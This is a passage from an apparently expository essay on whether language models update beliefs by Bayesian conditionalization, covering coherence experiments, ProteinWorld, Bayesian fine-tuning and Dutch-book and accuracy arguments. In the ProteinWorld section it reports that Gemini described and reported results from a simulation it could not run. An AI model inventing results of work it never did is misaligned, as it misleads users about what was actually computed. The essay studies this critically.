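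- the probability of each name without the evidence (the prior);
- the probability of the evidence sentence after each name (the likelihood);
- the probability of each name after the evidence sentence (the posterior).

For any two names, the log odds should change by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between this expected change and the change that actually occurs. Imran and colleagues had GPT-4o write the material for ten categories, each with at least five names or other options, 20 pieces of evidence and three conversation histories, which gave 6,460 comparisons. They then tested models from five families, none of them trained further to follow instructions:

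| Family | Weights, in billions | Coefficient | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.6 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 and 10 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 and 8 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3.1 and 15 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 |

Across all the models, the coefficient correlated with the logarithm of the number of weights at 0.906. It also rose with scores on four of six standard benchmarks. Imran and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 that found no such improvement. They suspect that comparison used a measure that penalises confident predictions.

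A correlation ignores the size of the updates, though. A model that always moved its log odds by a tenth of the right amount would still have a correlation of 1. The gradient in the last column measures the size and should also be 1. If the evidence is nine times as probable after "Jane Austen" as after "William Shakespeare", even odds should become 9 to 1. With the largest Qwen2.5 model's gradient of 0.48, they typically become only about 2.9 to 1, or a probability of 0.74 instead of 0.90.

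Measurement noise may cause some of this shortfall. The probability of a whole sentence depends on its exact wording, which adds noise to the expected changes and lowers the gradient even if the updates are perfect. With perfect updates, the gradient would equal the square of the correlation, which is 0.55 for the same model, so noise could explain much of the gap between 0.48 and 1. Imran and colleagues leave the cause open, but they found lower gradients for less probable evidence sentences.

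The test is also closely related to order effects. The prior times the likelihood is the probability of a text that names the author first and gives the preference second. The posterior uses the same two sentences in the other order. A model passes exactly when swapping the sentences changes the probability of the Austen text and the Shakespeare text by the same factor. The coefficient therefore measures a kind of order invariance, and larger models come closer to it on short passages of ordinary prose. The largest model tested had 15 billion weights, so this trend may not continue in much larger models.

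### A bad prior or a bad update?

A model can update correctly from an inaccurate prior. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models sequences of tosses from biased coins to separate the effect of the prior from that of updating. They found that the models often had biased priors before seeing any tosses, but then broadly followed Bayes' rule. The remaining deviations came mainly from the priors.

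A model's initial bias fades as evidence accumulates. If a model starts as though it had already seen 7 heads in 10 tosses, and then sees 30 heads in 100, it should predict heads with probability 37/110, or 0.34, which is close to the observed frequency of 0.30. Enough tosses can make a model "act Bayesian" in this sense. This is a weaker condition than exchangeability, which Falck and colleagues tested with more sensitive statistics and often found to fail.

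Gupta and colleagues also found that the tosses in the prompt outweighed an explicit instruction about the coin's bias. This could be correct Bayesian updating, because only a reasoner who treated the instruction as certain would have to stick to it. Suppose a reasoner is 90% sure of an instruction that the coin lands heads 80% of the time, and otherwise considers every bias equally probable. If she sees 8 heads in 20 tosses, they favour the alternative to the instruction by about 550 to 1, and her confidence in the instruction falls to under 2%.

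### One conversation or several

Before testing how models update, Filbry and colleagues checked whether the models' stated probabilities were coherent at a single moment. They took questions about future events from ForecastBench and wrote related versions of each. Ten scenarios tested whether the probabilities of an event and its negation added up to 1. Ten tested whether a stricter condition ever got a higher probability than a looser one, and ten tested whether two wordings of the same question got the same answer. The models were Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-2.5-32B.

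When each question had its own conversation, the models violated the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election and a non-Democrat 55%. At those prices, a pair of bets that each paid 1 for a win would cost 1.05 and return exactly 1. When the questions came one after another in the same conversation, violations fell sharply for all three models, to 10% of the scenarios for Gemini and 1 of 30 scenarios for Gemma.

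The test probably exaggerates the incoherence across conversations, because it counts any deviation, however small, and the models' answers were partly random. If a model answers 0.4 half the time and 0.6 half the time, both to a question and to its negation, the two answers add up to 1 on average. But only half of the individual pairs add up to 1. Some gaps are still too large to dismiss this way. Gemini put the probability of a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 2026 at 35%, and the probability of no blockade or quarantine at 88%.

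The coherence within a conversation is also less impressive than it looks, since the model can read its previous answer and subtract it from 100%. If asked about the blockade first, it could give 35% for a blockade and then 65% for no blockade. If asked about no blockade first, it could give 88% for no blockade and then 12% for a blockade. Both conversations would be coherent, but their probabilities for a blockade would be 23 percentage points apart. Filbry and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of any persistent representation shared between conversations, not to an inability to apply the rules.

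Even within a conversation, a model may have no stable belief unless it writes the belief down. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told models to secretly choose one of ten numbers and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, they asked in a side branch of the conversation which number the model had chosen. In 43% of turns, GPT-4o named a different number than it had the time before. Its choice stopped changing only when the chosen number was in the prompt.

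Luo and colleagues rightly count this as a failure to keep to a goal, but some of the changes would be consistent with conditionalization. A text predictor that never chose a number has only a distribution over the ten numbers. If 23 is the most probable and the predictor then answers "yes" to "Is the number even?", it should drop 23 and name another number.

### Twenty questions

In their first test of updating, Filbry and colleagues had a model try to identify one of 40 animals by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. No one can write down the correct posterior over all animals, so the test measures only whether the model's own probabilities agree with each other. After each answer, the model judged how well each animal on its current list fitted the whole history. The researchers rescaled these judgements to add up to 1 and treated them as the model's posterior. For comparison, they asked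 the same model how probable each single answer was for each animal, multiplied these probabilities together for each animal, and rescaled the products.

For instance, a model might give three answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 if the animal is an otter, and 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 if it is a capybara. The products are 0.729 and 0.405, so if those are the only candidates, the otter should get a probability of 0.64. If the model instead rates the otter's fit at 0.95 and the capybara's at 0.2, those ratings amount to a probability of 0.83 for the otter.

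Filbry and colleagues tested five models (Qwen-2.5-32B, Phi-4, two Gemma 4 models and Qwen-3.6-35B) without letting them write out any reasoning before answering. All five diverged substantially from the comparison posterior after only a few questions. The three newer models also have a reasoning mode, which greatly reduced the divergence. In that mode, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

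The improvement may come partly from a change in measurement, because the researchers used token probabilities for the models without reasoning and stated probabilities for those with it. In Li, He and Li's experiment, switching from token to stated probabilities alone more than halved the violations. The multiplication also assumes that the answers are independent given the animal. If a model is unsure whether a capybara counts as large, it might give "yes" a probability of 0.5 for both "Is it large?" and "Would most people call it big?". The product is 0.25, but the probability that the capybara fits both answers is about 0.5, because the two questions are nearly the same. The test would therefore penalize a model that correctly said 0.5.

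### ProteinWorld

The second task avoids both problems. Filbry and colleagues wrote a program that generates worlds of fictional proteins, which no model could have seen in training. Each of the five worlds had eight proteins with eight numerical attributes, and six experiments that gave information about those attributes. The prompt gave the model the prior, every probability distribution, and the results so far, and the model had to state a probability for each protein. It did this both with and without reasoning, so its probabilities were measured the same way in both conditions.

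In the simple version, each experiment reveals one attribute exactly, and the attribute has a Gaussian distribution for each protein. The likelihood for a protein is then the height of its bell curve at the measured value. In one example with four proteins and a uniform prior, the measured value was −1.47. For the protein Xylocorein, the attribute has mean −0.78 and variance 0.43, which makes the height 0.354. For Nebulase, the mean is 0.94, the variance 0.81 and the height 0.012. The measurement practically rules out the other two proteins, so the posterior for Xylocorein is 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967.

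Without reasoning, Gemma-4-31B gave Xylocorein a probability of 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357. It ranked the proteins correctly, but the evidence favours Xylocorein by 29 to 1 and the model treated it as less than 2 to 1. This was typical of the newer models, while the older ones did little better than chance. With reasoning, the model wrote out the formula, calculated each height, applied Bayes' theorem and got 0.967.

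The full experiment had the same pattern over 40 runs. Without reasoning, the KL divergence from the correct posterior was large after a few experiments. The models also used their probabilities to choose the next experiment, and they ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true protein than a Bayesian who chose her own experiments. With reasoning, the divergence stayed close to zero however many experiments there were. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or cases in which the model ran out of tokens before finishing, often after finding the right answer early and rechecking it for thousands of tokens.

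In the hard version, the attributes depend on one another in nonlinear ways and the experiments are noisy, so no formula gives the likelihood. The standard solution is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random sets of attributes for each protein and averages how well they predict the results. Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini-2.5-Pro on this version. In one example with two experimental results, it gave these posteriors:

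| Protein | Correct | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 27% | 85% | 0% |
| Chronocortin | 36% | 37% | 10% | 55% |
| Luminase | 16% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 21% | 1% | 45% |

With reasoning only, Gemini identified the need for a simulation, described one and reported results from it, although it could not run code. When told not to simulate, it reasoned from the average attributes of each protein and ruled out two proteins with a combined probability of 42%. Conditionalization could never restore them. With a Python environment, Gemini wrote a correct simulation with a million draws per protein, and its posterior was about as accurate as sampling noise allows. Across the hard runs, code reduced both the divergence and the performance gap to nearly zero.

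Inventing simulation results is not something all reasoning models do. Gemma-4-31B noticed that it couldn't run code and went straight to rough approximations.

### Whose updating is it?

A model that writes out Bayes' theorem and fills in the numbers is arguably solving an exercise rather than revising its beliefs. When the same model didn't write out the working, it gave Xylocorein a probability of 0.643, so its weights evidently don't perform this update during ordinary prediction. By contrast, a small transformer trained from scratch on a known prior produces the posterior predictive in a single pass.

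Conditionalization doesn't specify how to calculate the new probabilities. A person who works out a posterior on paper and then adopts it has conditionalized just as much as someone who does it in her head. But the reasoner must go on to use that posterior, and ProteinWorld provides little evidence about whether models do. Each step's prompt contained the original prior and all the results, so a model could solve every step perfectly without carrying over any belief from the step before.

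The exercise also supplies a prior and a likelihood function, which are hard to come by elsewhere. A doctor's question, for example, includes neither. The animal game is closer to ordinary belief revision because the model has to supply the likelihoods from its own knowledge. In that game, even the best model was only mostly consistent, for about ten questions.

In an existing system, BED-LLM, a model supplies only the probability of one answer given one animal, and ordinary software does all the Bayesian calculation. When Filbry and colleagues replaced this system with a single prompt to work through the procedure, three reasoning models identified the animals about as well as before. This suggests that the software no longer helps much in this game. The score depended only on finding the animal, so it isn't evidence that the models' probabilities are right. Filbry and colleagues still recommend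 keeping an explicit record of the current probabilities, partly because models lose coherence between conversations.

A model's choices can show whether it uses the probabilities it states. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave models descriptions of patients, asked for the probability of a diagnosis, and asked for a decision in a separate conversation. If the stated probability reflects everything the model can tell about whether a patient is ill, the decision should add no information about who is ill. Suppose a model states a 30% probability of illness for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill. It chooses to treat 40 patients, 20 of whom are ill, while 10 of the other 60 are ill. The decisions separate the ill from the healthy better than the stated probability does, so the model used information that is not in its stated probability.

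Yamin and colleagues found such discrepancies in four medical settings, although they were small for the strongest models. Their test makes almost no assumptions about the model's preferences, except that they depend only on the action and the patient's true condition, and it allows for random choices. A model can pass with inaccurate probabilities, or by acting and answering at random. So the test can show that a model's choices depend on more than its stated probability, but it can't show that the probability came from a Bayesian update.

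### Training on a Bayesian's answers

The other approach is to train the model to update. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) used a task in which an assistant recommends flights and has to infer a user's fixed preferences over five rounds. In each round, the assistant sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, then learns which one the user preferred. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

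Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned one version of their models to reproduce a Bayesian program's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and another to name the flight the user preferred. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) replicated the main result. The version of Gemma-2 9B trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true answers. The original model's agreement rate was close to the one third expected from guessing.

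Training on the Bayesian program's recommendations works better than training on the true answers, even though some of the recommendations are wrong. By the log-loss argument, unlimited training on the true answers should also lead to the posterior predictive, but the true answers are noisier. If the evidence so far gives the three flights probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first flight is the true answer only half the time, while the Bayesian program makes the same recommendation whenever it is given this evidence. A model can learn a consistent response from fewer examples. The comparison also somewhat favours the Bayesian-trained model, since the score measures agreement with the program it was trained to imitate.

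The same difference affects how we should read the trained model's probabilities. A model that learns to reproduce a single recommendation minimizes its log loss by giving that recommendation a probability of 1, even if the evidence only slightly favours it. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the trained models were more decisive than the Bayesian program, and sharpened the program's probabilities before comparing the two. So the training teaches the model which flight a Bayesian would recommend, but doesn't directly teach it how confident she would be.

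### Beliefs inside the trained model

Tsvilodub and colleagues then fitted linear probes to predict the Bayesian program's probabilities for the user's preferences from each model's activations. They could recover the preferences from the middle layers of both fine-tuned models, but not from the original model. To test whether the models used this information, the researchers replaced part of the activations with a pattern typical of a different belief, such as that the user likes low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should.

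| Measure | Trained on the Bayesian's answers | Trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian's recommendation | 84% | 69% |
| KL divergence of decoded beliefs, before the last round | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Correct response to an inserted belief (chance is about 50%) | 77% | 52% |
| Agreement if a program chooses, using the decoded beliefs | 86% | 78% |

Both models thus contain information about the user's preferences, but only the one trained on the Bayesian's answers clearly uses it. In the last row, a program calculated the best flight from each model's decoded beliefs, which tests the quality of the beliefs separately from how the model uses them. The program barely improved on the Bayesian-trained model's own choices, but it beat the other model by 9 percentage points. Exchanging the inserted patterns between the models had a similar effect. Patterns from the Bayesian-trained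 model raised the other model's score from 52% to 61%, still well short of 77%.

The probes might miss part of what a model represents, so the 86% limit applies to the decoded beliefs and may not apply to the model's own. The beliefs were also spread over many positions and layers, and changing one position in one layer had no effect.

A Bayesian reaches the same answer whether it updates after every round or processes all the evidence at the end. To test which route the trained model uses, Tsvilodub and colleagues restricted the flow of information inside the network so that only one was possible at a time. The model's agreement with the Bayesian fell from 84% to 68% when it could only gather all the evidence at once, and to 56% when it could only pass a belief from round to round. The model therefore seems to depend more on rereading the evidence than on revising a stored posterior. Its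 recommendations were about as good when the rounds came in a different order, which is consistent with either route.

### Transfer to new tasks

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models can learn this kind of reasoning from examples and generalise it to new domains. That would matter because few tasks come with a Bayesian program to copy. The evidence about internal beliefs is narrower. Tsvilodub and colleagues found the same overall pattern in versions of Llama and Qwen, but only on the flight task, and they leave open whether the pattern is specific to inferring preferences.

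Training a model to make Bayesian recommendations may not improve the probabilities it states. After learning to choose flights as a Bayesian would, a model might still give probabilities for a blockade and for no blockade that add up to 123%. The consistency loss that Kim and colleagues propose would not fix this by itself, because it makes a model's repeated answers agree with one another without checking them against evidence. Researchers could test for transfer directly by giving the same model Filbry and colleagues' animal game and forecasting questions before and after the flight training. With the reasoning mode off, any improvement would have to come from the changed weights rather than a written calculation.

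## What does a departure from conditionalization cost?

According to the betting argument mentioned at the start, a plan to depart from conditionalization can lead to bets that together lose money whatever happens. The argument comes from a 1972 course handout by the philosopher David Lewis, now available as *Why conditionalize?* (Lewis, 2010). Paul Teller published it in 1973, with credit to Lewis.

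Suppose a learner gives E a probability of 0.5, and gives A a probability of 0.8 if E is true. Its training rule will predictably leave it at 0.6 for A after it learns E. A bettor who knows this offers three trades:

1. The learner pays 0.8 for a ticket worth 1 if A is true. If E turns out false, the bettor cancels the ticket and refunds the price.
2. The learner pays 0.1 for a ticket worth 0.2 if E is true.
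3. If E turns out true, the bettor buys back the first ticket at the learner's new price, 0.6.

| Learner's gain or loss | E and A | E but not A | Not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ticket | +0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Second ticket | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Resale | −0.4 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Total | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The loss is the size of the departure, 0.2, times the probability of E. If training left the learner at 0.9 instead, the bettor would take the other side of every trade and make 0.05. *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (Skyrms, 1993) gives this general formula and the converse, that a learner with coherent probabilities is safe if it conditionalizes. Anything a bettor can achieve by trading with such a learner twice, he could achieve by trading once, before the evidence arrives.

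### What the argument needs

- **The bettor must be able to predict the departure.** *Dutch book arguments and consistency* points out that a learner without an updating rule fixed in advance can adopt any new probabilities it likes after the evidence arrives without exposing itself to a sure loss.
- **The same party must honour the earlier and later bets.** If one firm makes the first two trades using the old model and another makes the third using the new one, neither firm has a sure loss.
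- **The possible pieces of evidence must form a partition.** Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, spells this out: exactly one of them will be true, and the learner must not mistake which. If the learner wrongly concluded that E was true, it would sell a ticket that the bettor had already cancelled, and the total would depend on A.

Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that the learner would foresee the loss and refuse the first trades. Skyrms replied that refusing doesn't help. If E occurs, the bettor can still offer 0.6 for a ticket on A, and the learner will sell him one because it will then consider 0.6 a fair price. That ticket will be worth 0.8 if E occurs, according to the learner's present probabilities, so refusing now has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the same amount the learner loses by accepting. If the bettor adds a small premium to every trade, the learner does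 better by accepting them all.

### Which failures produce a sure loss?

Forgetting can produce a sure loss. Suppose a model gives an old fact a probability of 0.99, and fine-tuning on unrelated biographies will lower this to 0.1 whatever they contain. A company that uses the model's probabilities as prices would buy a ticket that pays $1 if the fact is true for $0.99 before fine-tuning and sell it for $0.10 afterward, losing $0.89 whether or not the fact is true. Someone who has run the same fine-tuning before could predict the drop and take the other side of both trades. If random seeds determine which facts the model forgets, this bettor can guarantee a profit only if the company also accepts bets, at the model's probabilities, on how the training will turn out.

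The bettor can also exploit the gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning. Suppose a model gives "B is A" a probability of 0.9 with "A is B" in its prompt, but only 0.03 after fine-tuning on "A is B". If the prompt and the training sentence count as the same evidence, 0.9 is the model's earlier probability for "B is A" conditional on that evidence. The bettor's guaranteed profit is then 0.87 times the probability that the evidence arrives.

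The bettor can't exploit an order effect in a prompt by using only one ordering. A model's fixed weights already determine its price for each continuation of each ordering, and that price stays the same when the ordering appears. But if two copies of the model are given the same tosses in different orders, and their prices for heads on the next toss are 0.6 and 0.8, he can buy a ticket on heads from the first copy for 0.6 and sell one to the second for 0.8, making 0.2 for certain. These bets are simultaneous, so the loss doesn't come from updating over time, and it requires someone who will honour both copies' prices.

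A failed martingale test doesn't produce a sure loss by itself. In the earlier 0-and-1 example, the price of a bet on the second item changes exactly as conditionalization requires. A sure loss becomes possible if the model's user believes the items are interchangeable. Suppose a company running a clinical trial uses a model that gives patient 51 a 0.50 probability of recovery and patient 100 a 0.56 probability. The bettor sells the company a ticket on patient 100 for 0.56 and buys one on patient 51 for 0.50. Since the company considers the patients interchangeable, it will also swap, at no charge, a ticket on "only patient 100 recovers" for one on "only patient 51 recovers". All the payoffs then cancel, and the company has lost 0.06.

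The probabilities that a model writes out are easier to exploit. The earlier model, which output "50%" and then either "90%" or "40%" with equal probability, can sell a ticket for 0.5 and buy it back for 0.9 or 0.4, so it loses 0.4 or gains 0.1. If it also bets 0.25 at even odds on the item that leads to "90%", it loses 0.15 in both cases.

### Foreseen memory loss

The same kind of argument seems to count people as irrational when they have done nothing wrong. Briggs takes an example from Talbott's *Two principles of Bayesian epistemology* (1991). You are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget this dinner, remembering only that you have spaghetti on 10% of evenings. A bettor can sell you a ticket on "I ate spaghetti tonight" for 1 now and buy it back for 0.1 after you forget. Yet you should be certain now, and 0.1 will be a sensible probability once the memory is gone.

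*Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (Christensen, 1991) gives a more dramatic case, in which you know that you are about to take a drug that will make you 99% sure you can fly by flapping your arms. Bas van Fraassen had used a similar betting argument to defend a principle called Reflection, which says that your probability for A, given that your later probability for A will be r, should be r. Reflection would require you to be 99% sure already that you can fly, which is absurd. According to Briggs, Christensen concludes that bets made at different times reveal no inconsistency. On this view, believing something today and its opposite tomorrow is no more inconsistent than two people disagreeing.

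Briggs replies that you could not plan if your earlier and later beliefs were as unrelated as those of two strangers. To keep the betting argument for conditionalization while rejecting the one for Reflection, Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. Believing both A and not-A is incoherent because no possible world makes both true, whereas suspecting that you have incoherent beliefs is only self-doubt, because you may be right. The test, adapted from G. E. Moore, is whether you can coherently *suppose* both things at once. Reflection is required only of people who are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that this test sets the standard for coherence too high and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. If so, defenders of conditionalization need another reason to accept one betting argument and reject the other.

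A company that owns a network loses money from the forgetting, whether or not philosophers call it irrational. The diner's excuse, that she has lost her evidence and could not have chosen a better memory, also doesn't fit every network. In Zheng and colleagues' biography experiment, most of the "forgotten" facts were still in the weights, and engineers can choose a training method that causes less forgetting.

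### Accuracy instead of bets

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, defend conditionalization without appealing to bets. They prove that it has higher expected epistemic utility than any other updating plan when the expectation is calculated with the learner's own earlier probabilities. Epistemic utility can be a measure of accuracy, such as log loss with its sign reversed.

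The proof is short. Let p be the learner's earlier distribution over possible worlds, q the distribution it plans to adopt after E, and L(q, w) the loss of q if the actual world is w. The worlds in which E is true contribute this much to the expected loss:

Σ p(w) L(q, w) = p(E) Σ p(w | E) L(q, w)

where both sums are over the worlds in which E is true. Now assume that every distribution expects itself to have a lower loss than any other, as is true of log loss. The right-hand sum is the loss that p(· | E) expects from q, so it is lowest when q is p(· | E) itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* uses the same assumption, which it calls Strong Propriety.

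In the betting example, a learner that moves to 0.8 after E has an expected log loss of 0.500 on A, and one that moves to 0.6 has an expected log loss of 0.592. The difference is 0.092, or 0.046 before anyone knows whether E is true. For the forgotten fact that fell from 0.99 to 0.1, the expected extra loss is about 2.2. The accuracy argument also covers order effects that no one could turn into a sure loss, because it doesn't require a bettor to predict the change or anyone to honour two sets of prices.

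But these expectations are calculated from the learner's own probabilities, which may be wrong. If A is true in only half the cases where E is, the learner that departs to 0.6 has an extra log loss of 0.02, while the one that conditionalizes has 0.22. A learner that knew this would already have had a different conditional probability. But one that only suspects its probabilities are unreliable may have a reason to depart from the rule.

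### When all the hypotheses are wrong

A misspecified model is one reason for such a suspicion. Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the influence of a bad prior shrinks as data accumulate, but that more data generally don't repair a bad model. Under standard conditions, the posterior still concentrates around the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the process that produced the data, but the posterior's width can be badly wrong.

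Suppose someone measures a quantity 100 times and assumes that the errors have a variance of 1 when the variance is really 4. With a flat prior, her posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1. But the average of her measurements has a standard deviation of 0.2, so her 95% intervals contain the true value only about 67% of the time. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/4 gives the posterior the correct width. If she used the same model for a second quantity whose errors really did have a variance of 1, this exponent would make the second quantity's interval twice as wide as it should be. Jewson notes that, in general, one exponent cannot correct the uncertainty about every parameter.

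Misspecification can also make predictions worse. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, generated each data point by tossing a fair coin. After heads, they drew x uniformly between −1 and 1 and set y to noise around 0. After tails, they put the point exactly at (0, 0). The learner considered polynomials of degree up to 50, including the correct curve, y = 0, but every hypothesis had the same amount of noise at every x.

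After 100 points, the standard posterior gave a wiggly average curve that predicted badly by squared error, even though the points at (0, 0) lie exactly on the correct curve and should have been harmless. In their main experiments, which used many independent inputs instead of powers of x, Grünwald and van Ommen found that the posterior shifted towards increasingly complex models as the data grew. Their method, SafeBayes, learns the exponent on the likelihood from the data. For the polynomials, it set the exponent to about 0.4, in effect counting 100 points as 40, and predicted very well. Choosing the exponent by a standard Bayesian method did not correct the problem nearly enough.

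The standard posterior fails here partly because it does well on log loss. Every polynomial without a constant term passes through (0, 0), so a mixture of many different curves can be narrow at x = 0 and spread out elsewhere, as the data are. No single hypothesis can do this, because each has constant noise. The mixture can therefore have a lower log loss than the best single hypothesis, even though its average curve is further from y = 0. Grünwald and van Ommen say that standard Bayes is fine for someone who only wants low log loss.

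This example is therefore a reason to temper when the goal is to estimate the curve well, but not when the goal is to predict with low log loss, as in training a language model. A better set of hypotheses would also make tempering unnecessary. Standard Bayes performed very well when Grünwald and van Ommen trained it only on the points away from (0, 0), for which the model was correct. They leave open how often real data cause this problem.

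Tempering still leaves a learner open to the betting argument. Take a learner with a uniform prior over a coin's bias and an exponent of 0.4. After one head, its prior implies a probability of 2/3 for a second, but its update gives only 0.583, so a bettor who knew the rule could make about 0.04 on each ticket. That loss seems acceptable in exchange for much better predictions, especially if no such bettor exists. Skyrms accepts trade-offs of this kind, saying that rationality does not require coherence no matter what, and that the disadvantages have to be weighed against the benefits.

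### When exact updating is out of reach

Large networks can't compute exact posteriors over their weights, so engineers choose among approximations. The philosophers Julia Staffel and Glauber De Bona have studied whether becoming less incoherent helps someone who cannot become fully coherent. They found that, with suitable measures, some ways of reducing incoherence always improve accuracy.

Gemini's forecasts were 0.35 for a blockade of Taiwan and 0.88 for no blockade. The nearest coherent pair is 0.235 and 0.765. Moving halfway there, to 0.2925 and 0.8225, cuts the sure loss from 0.23 to 0.115. It also lowers the total squared error by about 0.02, whether or not a blockade happens.

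However, some changes that make forecasts coherent also make them less accurate. Changing the forecasts to 0.90 and 0.10 would make them coherent, but if no blockade happened, the squared error would rise from 0.14 to 1.62. A model that subtracts its previous answer from 100% becomes coherent without necessarily moving towards the nearest coherent pair, so its accuracy isn't guaranteed to improve.

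The first improvements in updating reduce expected log loss the most. If the learner in the betting example moved to 0.7 after E instead of 0.6, the sure loss would halve, from 0.1 to 0.05, but the expected extra log loss after E would fall by almost three quarters, from 0.092 to 0.026. The practical effect of an error depends on the decision. A doctor who treats every patient whose probability of illness is above one half acts the same at 0.6 as at 0.8. In Filbry and colleagues' protein task, however, the errors left models with much less probability on the true protein.

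A small error now can also cause a large loss later. In the earlier example based on Kessler and colleagues' experiment, an approximate posterior gave a region of weights a probability of 10^−12 instead of 0.001. The expected extra log loss from that error is only about 0.02. If the next task's data then favour the region by a factor of a million, the extra loss rises to about 13.8. Such data are very unlikely under the exact posterior, so the average extra loss stays small. But engineers choose the next task, and they may choose one that is unlikely under the posterior.
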